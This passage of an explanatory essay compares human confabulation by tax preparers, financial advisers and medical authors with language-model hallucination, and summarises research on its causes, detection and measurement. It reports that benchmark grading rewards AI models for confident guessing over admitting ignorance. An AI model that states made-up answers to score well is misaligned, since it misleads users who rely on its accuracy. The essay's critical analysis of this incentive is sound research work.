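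The sample was too small to represent the industry, and the investigators did not visit law or accountancy firms. In most states at the time, anyone could prepare tax returns for money without passing an exam, so the visits show what can happen where nobody checks an adviser's knowledge. McTigue also recalled an earlier comparison of states, based on returns for 2001. In Oregon, which required preparers to study and pass a test, the odds that a preparer's return was accurate were 72 per cent higher than for comparable returns elsewhere in the country. California, which required courses but no general test, did worse than the rest of the country. Two states are too few to show whether testing made the difference.

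The tax authority's audits for 2006 to 2009 found errors in an estimated 60 per cent of returns by paid preparers and 50 per cent of those that people completed themselves. These figures make preparers look worse than they are, because people tend to hire a preparer when their affairs are complicated, and a preparer's return can be wrong because of what the client said.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

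A tax preparer can look up whether tips count as income, but financial advisers more often go wrong on a general belief that no official guidance will correct. Many recommend actively managed funds, whose managers charge to choose investments, over cheaper index funds that follow a market. The typical active fund does not earn back its fees. Because many advisers receive a commission on the funds they sell, it is natural to suspect that they know this and recommend the funds anyway.

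Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested the suspicion by looking at how advisers invested their own savings. Their 2018 draft covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013. On average, clients held only 1.5 per cent of their investments in index funds, and advisers 1.2 per cent. The funds advisers held charged slightly more than those their clients held (2.43 per cent a year against 2.36), and advisers were slightly more likely to buy funds that had recently risen. After costs, both groups trailed comparable market benchmarks by about three percentage points a year.

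Clients might have chosen these funds themselves and picked advisers who agreed with them. To check, the researchers followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the business. Before the change, about 1 per cent of these clients' purchases coincided with purchases by their next adviser. Afterwards the figure more than quadrupled, so the clients were following the adviser.

Advisers do not seem to buy poor funds merely as a sales technique, so that they can tell clients they own them too. More than 400 advisers in the data left the profession, and nearly 90 per cent of them kept an account with their old firm. They went on buying expensive, actively managed funds even though they had no more clients to persuade. Advisers whose own portfolios were large compared with their clients' also invested more like their clients than other advisers did, although they would have lost the most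 money by pretending. The average adviser would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying his clients' portfolios exactly, and the funds he bought only for himself were on the whole worse than the ones he recommended.

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that make advisers money, such as chasing recent winners. Others, such as those made up of very cheap index funds, ran against the advisers' interests. The advisers encouraged the auditors to chase returns, and pushed expensive active funds on those who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio and needed no change.

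The researchers set each supposed client's situation in advance, so they could see that advisers reinforced errors that earned the advisers money and undid good decisions that didn't, as we would expect if commissions shaped their advice. But an adviser who sincerely thought active funds were better would also have told the owner of an index fund to switch. The experiment recorded what advisers told other people to buy, and only the advisers' own investments could show whether they believed their advice.

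The Canadian accounts are good evidence that most of these advisers were sincere, but they cannot explain why people with such profitable beliefs are so common in the profession. Advisers do not seem to have learned these beliefs on the job, since those who had previously been clients already invested in much the same way. The 2018 draft says firms may prefer to hire people who will sincerely recommend expensive funds, but describes this as unlikely at the two firms in the sample, which did little screening. It also does not rule out ordinary conflicts of interest among other advisers, and a 2015 draft, *Costly Financial Advice*, reports that advisers in the data sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves. Canadian financial firms helped fund the research.

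Commissions can therefore do harm without making anyone lie, if they keep advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds in business. Clients do little to prevent this, since in the Canadian data, advisers who bought costly and poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients than their colleagues. Schoar, in a statement published by Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, worried that poorly informed clients make it hard for honest advisers to compete with those who exaggerate. Better-informed clients may not help much, however, because the Canadian clients whose files recorded moderate or high financial knowledge paid higher fund fees than those with low knowledge.

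### Misreported sources

Professionals also get their sources wrong. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in medical journals, where they can compare a claim with the article it cites. They call any claim attributed to a source a "quotation", even if it is a paraphrase. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 per cent of quotations were wrong, including the 11.9 per cent that were seriously wrong. An update by the same researchers, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covered 46 studies and 32,074 quotations and lowered the estimates to 16.9 per cent wrong and 8.0 per cent seriously wrong.

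Many of the older studies counted references instead of quotations, which made the error rate look higher because an article may cite one reference several times. With the new way of counting, the original 28 studies give 17.0 per cent, so the fall does not mean that authors have become more careful. A separate recalculation from 2017, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, put the figure at 14.5 per cent for original research articles. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s. They also estimated that a further study could find anything from 5 to 46 per cent, because error rates vary so widely between studies.

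In one of the serious errors, an article stated that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources it cited did not mention the syndrome. In a minor error, an article referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. About 5 per cent of quotations cited an article that had itself taken the claim from another source. Many researchers count this as an error too, partly because such second-hand claims are often wrong.

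Unlike an adviser answering a client on the spot, these writers could have reopened the source at any time before publication, and most of the studies covered peer-reviewed articles. The rates therefore suggest that having a source within reach does not help much if the writer feels no need to look at it again. They may be less informative about consultations, where advisers seldom cite anything and clients seldom ask them to.

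### What the consultation changes

Clients usually hire an adviser because they cannot judge the matter themselves, so they are less able to catch an error than a reader who can look up a doubtful citation. A waitress told that her refund is $7,522 has no reason to suspect that the right figure is $3,804, and if the tax authority ever tells her, it will be after she has filed the return. The investors in Canada could see their advisers' own accounts only if the advisers chose to show them, and when a fund has a bad year, it is hard to tell bad advice from bad luck.

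Clients also expect an answer. The Denver hospitalists gave one in every case, without seeing the patient or the record, because both the custom of curbside consultation and the study's procedure called for it. This expectation probably leads people to guess when they would otherwise stay silent, as Senator Baker's questions did with John Dean. But none of these studies varied the pressure to answer, so they cannot show how much false advice it causes.

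An adviser can guard against this by asking for more facts, but he has to know which ones matter. The ferry lawyer will ask where the stairs were only if he knows that accidents at sea have their own deadline. A checklist can prompt questions an adviser wouldn't think to ask. American law requires tax preparers to work through one before they claim the credit that the waitress wanted for her children, and to ask further questions if a client's answers seem inconsistent. Even so, three of the ten preparers who served the waitress claimed the credit for the wrong child.

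An adviser can also look things up. This works well when he knows he has forgotten a figure, but it helps much less when he is sure of a wrong rule, because nothing prompts him to check it.

If a case is too complicated, a professional can refer the client to a colleague or insist on a full consultation. Doctors seem to think this should happen fairly often. In earlier surveys that Burden and colleagues cite, the share of informal questions that needed a formal consultation ranged from 11 to 53 per cent, and the Denver hospitalists put it at 38 per cent.

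Finally, an adviser can correct himself later, which is rarely possible when he writes to a stranger. A doctor who sees the same patient again in a month may notice that the treatment isn't working. But the patient has to come back and tell him the truth, and Levy and colleagues found that patients were especially likely to keep quiet about advice they had rejected or not understood.

### How much of it is confabulation?

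None of these studies measures how much false advice is confabulation in the strict sense. That would require knowing what the adviser remembered while speaking and whether he noticed that something was missing. Any of the possible explanations for what the ferry lawyer said could also apply to the preparer who said the waitress didn't have to report her tips, and the investigator would have recorded the same statement in each case.

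The Canadian advisers are the easiest to classify. They held the same belief for years and invested their own savings based on it, so however they first came to it, they were not making up an answer mid-conversation.

For the others, repetition gives a partial clue. When many preparers in different offices say that a client cannot claim for child care without a Social Security number, they probably all learned the same simplified rule, since they are unlikely to have invented it separately. An answer that only one adviser gives, and that he cannot trace to any source, is more likely to be confabulated. Asking him where he got it may not settle the matter, because his answer might be no more reliable than the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing their stockings.

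## What happens in a language model when it makes something up?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question several hundred times without earlier answers affecting later ones. They couldn't do this with a tax preparer, who would remember the question. With many models, they can also read the probability of each answer. This lets them separate causes of made-up answers that look identical in a single conversation.

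*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces false answers to both stages of training. The first stage makes some errors almost unavoidable, and the second rewards guessing. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

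### Errors from prediction alone

A base model is a language model that has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that a good base model will produce falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true. This needs a proof because some programs make no false statements, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that recites passages from an error-free training text. But the first stage of training is meant to produce a model that estimates how likely any plausible text is, including text that was not in the training material, and neither program does that.

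The proof compares producing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random. We can use a language model to sort the pile by reading the probability it gives each statement and accepting those above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at one divided by the number of possible false statements. They then prove that

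share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of the pile sorted wrongly − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

The model can sort a statement wrongly in two ways. If it accepts a false one, it gives that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a true one, the training text contains a statement to which the model gives a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model produces statements below the threshold about as often as the training text contains them. Little of that output can be true, because there are few true statements and each has a tiny probability, so the rest must be false. The formula doubles the sorting error because true and false statements each make up only half of the pile.

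If a birthday never occurs in the training text, a model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, so it is wrong about half of the pile. Doubling that error rate gives 100 per cent. Subtracting 1/364, the ratio of valid dates to false ones, and a miscalibration of zero leaves 99.7 per cent. A direct calculation gives the same figure, because a model that picks dates at random names a wrong one 364 times out of 365.

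The miscalibration term is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the training text and how often they appear in the model's output. Training tends to keep this gap small, since a model with a large gap would predict text better if the probabilities of all those statements went up or down together. A program that always outputs "I don't know" avoids errors but has a large gap. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a related result that didn't cover questions or "I don't know" answers. They stressed that neither the design of the network nor the quality of the text is the cause.

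Kalai and colleagues think that writing one word at a time explains little about why models make things up. In the popular explanation, a model that has begun a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" has to end it with some date. The researchers point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their proof covers any program fitted to the distribution of language, however it generates text.

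### Facts that occur only once

Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no such pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, compares this to a program that can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough labelled photographs, but can't learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph, however many it is trained on. A language model can still learn Einstein's birthday, because many documents repeat it.

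Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong by counting the ones that appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing worked out that the share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So about a fifth of further birthday questions drawn from the same mix will concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A calibrated base model has no information about these dates and will nearly always get them wrong.

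The number of facts that occur once therefore indicates how many are missing, and the model may still get those particular facts right. The full theorem also subtracts some corrections, which come to about two percentage points with 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million mentions. That leaves a minimum error rate of 18 per cent before any allowance for miscalibration. With only a million mentions, the guaranteed minimum would be below 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the share of single mentions, so 20 per cent is close to the lowest achievable rate in this idealised setting.

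The setting assumes that each answer is independent of the others and can be written in only one way. Much legal knowledge doesn't fit these assumptions. A deadline, for example, follows from a statute that many pages repeat and explain. The starting page of an obscure judgment fits them much better, as a birthday does.

The earlier theory also used an odd definition of a fact. According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Vempala count a statement as a fact if it appears in the documents from which the training text is drawn. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version instead counts plausible falsehoods as hallucinations, but it still assumes that the training text has no errors. Real training text has errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their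 minimum.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, because raters can mark false answers down. Models still make confident guesses, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank.

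Suppose a model's best answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, the expected score for giving that answer is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points. "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even if the guess is a random birthday.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question should state a confidence level, t, below which the model should not answer. A wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (their paper mistakenly prints 2). The 30 per cent guess then has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model does better to abstain. Guessing and abstaining have equal expected scores when the chance of being right is 75 per cent.

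| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, errors cost nothing | Expected score, errors cost 3 points | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies with the question and the user. Kalai and colleagues therefore accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. One model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

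"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10, and it might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fairly good answer that contains a falsehood. The paper argues that adding a few tests for hallucination would change little while the main rankings continue to favour models that guess.

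OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, the older model would score −201 per hundred questions and the newer one −56. A program that answered nothing would score zero and beat both, but the comparison is harsh because neither model had instructions that mentioned a penalty.

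These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, because the two models differ in many ways. Kalai and colleagues rely on proofs and a survey of benchmarks, and did not train one model under both kinds of grading. OpenAI also says that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations. The tests affect what developers choose to build, and a developer who cared more about errors than rankings could reward models for abstaining today.

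Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI adds that a small model may recognise its limits more easily than a large one. A model with no Māori can abstain from a question in that language, whereas one with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

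### The familiar name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe one mechanism by which a model either answers or declines. They found that a "can't answer" response is active by default and that a familiar-looking name suppresses it. This works well when the model has also learned the facts about that person. If it has learned little beyond the name, the name still suppresses the default, and the most likely continuation may be made up.

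This would explain why a model can decline a question about an unknown person but give false details about someone slightly better known. It fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why training favours guessing, though they do not look at what happens inside the network. It doesn't explain every false answer, because a model can also give false details about someone on whom it has plenty of correct information.

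### Different causes of the same answer

The chatbot that told the ferry client "three years" could have gone wrong in several ways, just as her lawyer could.

The training text may have been wrong. If enough websites state that every injury claim has a three-year deadline, a model that predicts text well will repeat the error. Engineers call this "garbage in, garbage out". This kind of error doesn't involve a missing fact or a badly graded guess, and the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

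The model may also lack the knowledge, because facts about accidents at sea were absent from the training text or appeared too rarely for the model to learn them. The birthday calculation describes this case.

A model may also fail to apply a rule it has learned. It might answer "two years" when asked for the deadline for claims by ship passengers, but "three years" when the client describes falling on a ferry's stairs, because the words "fell" and "stairs" occur mostly in discussions of ordinary accidents. Kalai and colleagues mention "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as a question that may mislead some models because it differs from their training data.

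Sometimes the program is badly suited to the task. In the 1980s, many language programs predicted each word from the previous two. Such a program can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer is too far back. If both continuations are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Current models have a similar difficulty with letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than letter by letter.

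Finally, the client may not have mentioned the ferry. "Three years" then correctly answers the question she typed but is wrong advice for her. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their theory doesn't cover such errors because its test for an error is based only on the question and the reply, and neither reveals the mistake.

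### Asking again in other words

The October 2026 paper *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Hazel Kim and colleagues, offers a practical way to tell missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge. They ask a model a question. If the answer is wrong, they ask again, rewording the question without changing its meaning or adding hints, slightly changing the instructions, and varying the randomness in the choice of tokens. They then classify the original error based on the model's new answers.

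If any attempt produces the right answer, the error counts as a semantic illusion. If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty in at least one, the error counts as expressed uncertainty and not as a hallucination. If every attempt is wrong and shows no doubt, the error counts as a confabulation.

People who fall for the question about Moses and the ark, which gave the semantic illusion its name, may answer it correctly another time, perhaps even when the wording is the same. Kim and colleagues suggest that in a model, too, the surrounding words can make an answer fit so well that the model gives it instead of the correct one. In the Moses question, the ark and the pairs of animals fit the answer "two" no matter who is said to have led them aboard.

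The researchers tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other short factual questions, with no documents to consult. They prepared 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten were enough for stable labels. When they told the models to give only an answer, 62 per cent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 per cent were confabulations and 2 per cent were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction allowing the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 per cent, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64 per cent.

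So most of the confabulations depended on instructions that left no room to express doubt. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that much false output is guessing that a different reward or request could prevent. But a single admission of ignorance among all the attempts is enough to change the label, so the result does not show that the models would usually have made one.

The test may also overstate how much a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer and becomes more likely with more attempts. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five settings for randomness make 450 combinations. A program that picked a random date each time would have about a 71 per cent chance of hitting a given birthday at least once, and its error would then count as a semantic illusion. Real models repeat their answers far more than such a program would, and Kim and colleagues recommend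 only about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness, which would reduce the program's chance to under 3 per cent. Lucky guesses are more likely on questions that have only a few plausible answers. In a typical semantic illusion, the models answered correctly on only 13 to 17 per cent of the paraphrases, so a model can count as knowing an answer that it gets right about once in seven attempts.

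Kim and colleagues also re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven detect errors by estimating the model's uncertainty. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", these seven missed on average half of the remaining confabulations, 36 per cent of the semantic illusions and 31 per cent of the answers labelled as expressed uncertainty. They were therefore best at flagging cases in which the model could already admit doubt. Results varied widely between methods.

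Correction was harder still. Methods that use uncertainty corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they caught and no more than 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside information did best on confabulations, but corrected only about 20 per cent of them. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added information often did not include the missing fact.

Kim and colleagues argue that this result is not simply built into the definition, even though an error that no rephrasing can fix will naturally resist methods that rephrase. They say that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appeared for methods that do no rephrasing. Methods that read the network's internal activity detected confabulations more often than semantic illusions. They also detected confabulations more often than did methods that looked for words of doubt in the answer.

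It is unclear which kind of error most earlier studies measured. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

### Two technical meanings of "confabulation"

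*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, even though its instructions are identical. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data, failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

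Yarin Gal of Oxford is a co-author of both papers, but the two definitions overlap only in part.

| Result of asking repeatedly | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Various wrong answers, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation when wrong | Semantic illusion, if the first answer was wrong |

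The sotorasib error is thus a clear example of confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues, but would be a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues. A widespread legal myth that a model repeats under every wording is a confabulation only for Kim and colleagues, even though the model has learned the myth. Their test can't distinguish a false belief in the training text from a gap in that text. Farquhar and colleagues' test separates those two cases better, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has learned the fact unreliably from one that has never learned it.

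Farquhar and colleagues detect arbitrary answers by sampling ten replies to a question and grouping those that mean the same. They use another language model to judge whether two replies imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the replies are spread. In its simplest form, entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of replies in each group. If all ten replies to the ferry client mean "three years", the entropy is 0. If six mean "three" and four mean "two", it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67, a sign that the answer may be arbitrary.

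The method needs no examples of known errors. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance and 69 per cent for the same calculation without grouping by meaning. Mistakes in the grouping can cause false alarms. In one case, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service was launched.

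Farquhar and colleagues conclude that arbitrary errors are a major share of all errors, because their method outperformed others that can also catch consistent errors. This evidence is indirect. They also withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors with them. A model that had thoroughly learned the wrong deadline would give ten identical replies, and their method would not flag the error.

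### What search and reasoning have changed

Withholding those passages produced more errors, which suggests that having the relevant text helps a model answer correctly. Some chatbots get such text by searching the web or a collection of documents, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this retrieval reduced hallucinations. Retrieval helps most when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. A model that has never learned the ferry deadline can copy it from the statute if the search finds the right page and the model uses it correctly.

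Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, help with a different group of errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company as DeepSeek-V3, spells out DEEPSEEK letter by letter and correctly counts one D. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning, but had not stopped. Writing out more steps can also cause errors, since a model may build on an early mistake instead of correcting it.

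In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that retrieval, consistency checks and training on human ratings all help, but report that even the most advanced models still produce confident falsehoods. Search also leaves the incentive to guess in place, because when it returns nothing useful, the usual grading still gives a guess a better expected score than "I don't know".

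The chatbot also can't use a search engine to find out that the client fell on a ferry if she never says so. It would have to ask her where the stairs were, and most benchmarks give no points for asking for clarification.

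## How alike are human confabulation and AI hallucination?

Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks people and language models make things up in the same way. Hallucinations, or confabulations, "are exactly what people do, we do it all the time", he said in a clip that seems to come from a 2023 talk in Toronto. His example was Gary Marcus, who had said that language models produce a kind of pastiche of web text. Hinton replied that a model stores no text, only the strengths of its internal connections, so Marcus must be making up how it works. Marcus transcribed the clip and answered it in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*.

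Hinton gave a fuller version of the argument in two lectures in January 2026. An unsigned summary of one of them, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), reports his view that the brain, when asked about an event, builds a plausible account from the strengths of its connections rather than retrieving a stored file. The account will be basically correct if the event happened a few minutes ago, but many of the details will be wrong if it happened years ago. The same site's summary of the other lecture, given in Hobart, adds that everything a person has learned since the event also affects the account. According to Stellar Moments, he sees no hard line between sounding plausible and making things up. In both lectures he cited John Dean's Watergate testimony as proof that honest people make things up without meaning to.

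Dean is a good example of reconstruction, but the summaries overstate his errors by saying that some of the meetings he described never happened. Both meetings that Neisser compared with the transcripts took place. Dean was most accurate about the report he had rehearsed. This fits Hinton's comparison well, because a language model is also most reliable on facts that are repeated in its training text.

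The comparison is weaker when the model never saw the fact in training. Dean had been in the room, so his account was a distorted version of something he had experienced. If Adam Kalai's birthday never appeared in DeepSeek-V3's training text, the model had no earlier record of it to distort when it gave three dates. Hinton's point about fading details can apply only to facts in the training text.

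### Marcus's reply

Marcus first objects that models do reproduce text. He points to the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, which included a hundred examples of ChatGPT continuing a short prompt with long stretches of existing articles. But he agrees that a network does not literally store its texts, and says it reconstructs them, sometimes coming very close to memorization. The two men disagree less here than their tone suggests. Exact repetition is compatible with Hinton's account of memory, since a person can recite a poem without keeping a copy of it in the brain, but it does show that a model can retain more than gist. In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton said that a neural network "won't literally remember the data at all". That may be true of how it stores information, but it is misleading about what it can output.

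Gary Marcus's second objection is that people rarely invent things wholesale. ChatGPT once stated that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He later found that an illustrator called Gary Oswalt had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and he suspects the model mixed up fragments of text about the two Garys. He has never met anyone who would make up something so outlandish except as a joke.

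Marcus makes an exception for people with mental disorders. This exception is necessary because the patient who told his radiologist about a friend's neurologist had invented the friend. Among healthy people, it is harder to find an example comparable to the AI's invented chicken. The closest were people who claimed to recognise nonexistent financial terms, but they supplied no details.

In his post *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argues that similar errors can have different causes. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from a disorder. A model has no intentions, ego or financial interests. It produces true and false statements by the same process, reconstructing the words that are likely in a given context. Marcus expects this process to produce some errors even with perfect data.

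Producing true and false statements by a single process does not separate models from people as clearly as Marcus thinks. If Hinton is right about memory, Dean's accurate account of his report and his inaccurate account of Nixon's praise also came from the same process. The ability to check one's own statements would be a clearer difference. Dean withdrew part of his statement when Senator Baker pressed him, whereas Marcus claims that models cannot check their own work at all.

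### Similar behaviour

De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) take a position between these in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* The researchers, most of whom work at the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands, say the similarity is mainly in observable behaviour. Both patients and models fill gaps and produce something coherent. But they call the mechanisms "fundamentally different". In human confabulation, a conscious person fails to place a memory in time, identify its source or check it. A language model predicts the next token and has no autobiographical memory.

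De Boer and colleagues look for a theory that covers both human and AI hallucinations. In one influential account of the brain, perception combines expectations with evidence from the senses, and people hallucinate when expectations outweigh the evidence. The researchers see a parallel in Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns speech into text. Whisper is more likely to insert words that nobody spoke when a recording contains silence or unclear speech, much as people with hearing loss are more likely to hear voices. The researchers find "hallucination" a better term for Whisper's errors than for ChatGPT's because Whisper at least starts from sound.

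The content can also look similar. The voices that patients hear are often abusive or threatening, and 38 per cent of Whisper's invented passages contain violence, sexual innuendo, stereotypes or other explicit harm. But de Boer and colleagues attribute Whisper's harmful output to patterns in its training data, not to anything like a patient's fears. They also say that Whisper does not carry out the kind of inference that the theory ascribes to the brain. The remaining similarity is prediction under uncertainty, which weather forecasting also involves, so it is too general to explain why a patient or a program makes a particular mistake.

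De Boer and colleagues think that models' errors often resemble those of patients who confabulate more than everyday human mistakes, whereas Hinton compares them with the errors of healthy people. The patients are a poor match in one important respect, because they are wrong mostly about their own lives and usually know who the president is. A model has no personal past to misremember, and many of its errors concern public facts.

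Gap-filling also describes language models better than it describes confabulating patients. Schnider's patients showed no special tendency to explain who the nonexistent Princess Lolita was. A model that gives details of a nonexistent article, as LLaMA-2 did for Berberette and colleagues, comes closer to the popular idea of confabulation than many people with the diagnosis do. However, De Boer and colleagues point out that a model has a gap because its training text lacked the information or training did not encode it well enough, not because it is missing the trace of an event. They would not call an error a confabulation if the training text was wrong, because the model is then misinformed.

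### Are the inventions better stories?

An earlier paper, *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024), used the analogy to defend AI hallucinations. It argues that people tell stories to make sense of incomplete information, and that models have a similar tendency. If so, removing every hallucination might also remove something useful for communication or creative writing.

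To test the idea, they trained a program on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not. The program then scored how much replies in three collections of dialogue resembled a story, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hallucinated replies scored higher on average than the others in all three collections.

| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
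| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (hallucinated replies) | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The results are weaker evidence about language models than they first appear. The difference is largest in FaithDial, where people wrote the original replies, and almost disappears in HaluEval, where ChatGPT produced all the hallucinated ones. Sui and colleagues also counted every reply in FaithDial and BEGIN without a hallucination label as true. In FaithDial that included generic and uncooperative replies, which are unlikely to resemble stories. They found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but the relationship was very weak. The paper is better evidence that people embellish when they go beyond their sources than that models do. Neither result would help the ferry client, because a more story-like answer would have been no more useful than "three years".

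### Memory tests for models

A more direct way to compare the two is to give models the tests that psychologists give people. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) did this with six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used 30 versions of each task, varying the wording and layout, because such small changes can alter a model's answers.

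| Task | Typical human result | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat digits in order | 7 digits | Nearly perfect at 50 digits |
| Repeat digits in reverse | 5 digits | Worse than in order; smaller models decline after 15 to 20 |
| Work out a changing rule for sorting cards | 70 to 80% correct | 27 to 44% correct |
| Respond to the middle letter when its neighbours call for the other response | 93 to 96% correct | About 40 to 60% correct |

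The digits remain in the text that the model is continuing, so repeating them is more like reading from a page than remembering. Hinton's account of reconstruction therefore describes what training leaves in a model's connections, but not how the model handles the current conversation. If the ferry client types that she fell on a Tuesday, the chatbot can refer to her exact words as long as they stay within the amount of text it can process. Her lawyer is more likely to remember the gist and may not remember the day.

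The models did much worse when they had to change or suppress a response. In the card task, the participant learns only whether each choice was right and has to infer the rule. The models often kept applying the old rule after it changed, and these errors made up 31 to 50 per cent of their answers. Further feedback did not help them, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on. The letter task allows only two responses, so a score of 40 to 60 per cent is about what guessing would produce.

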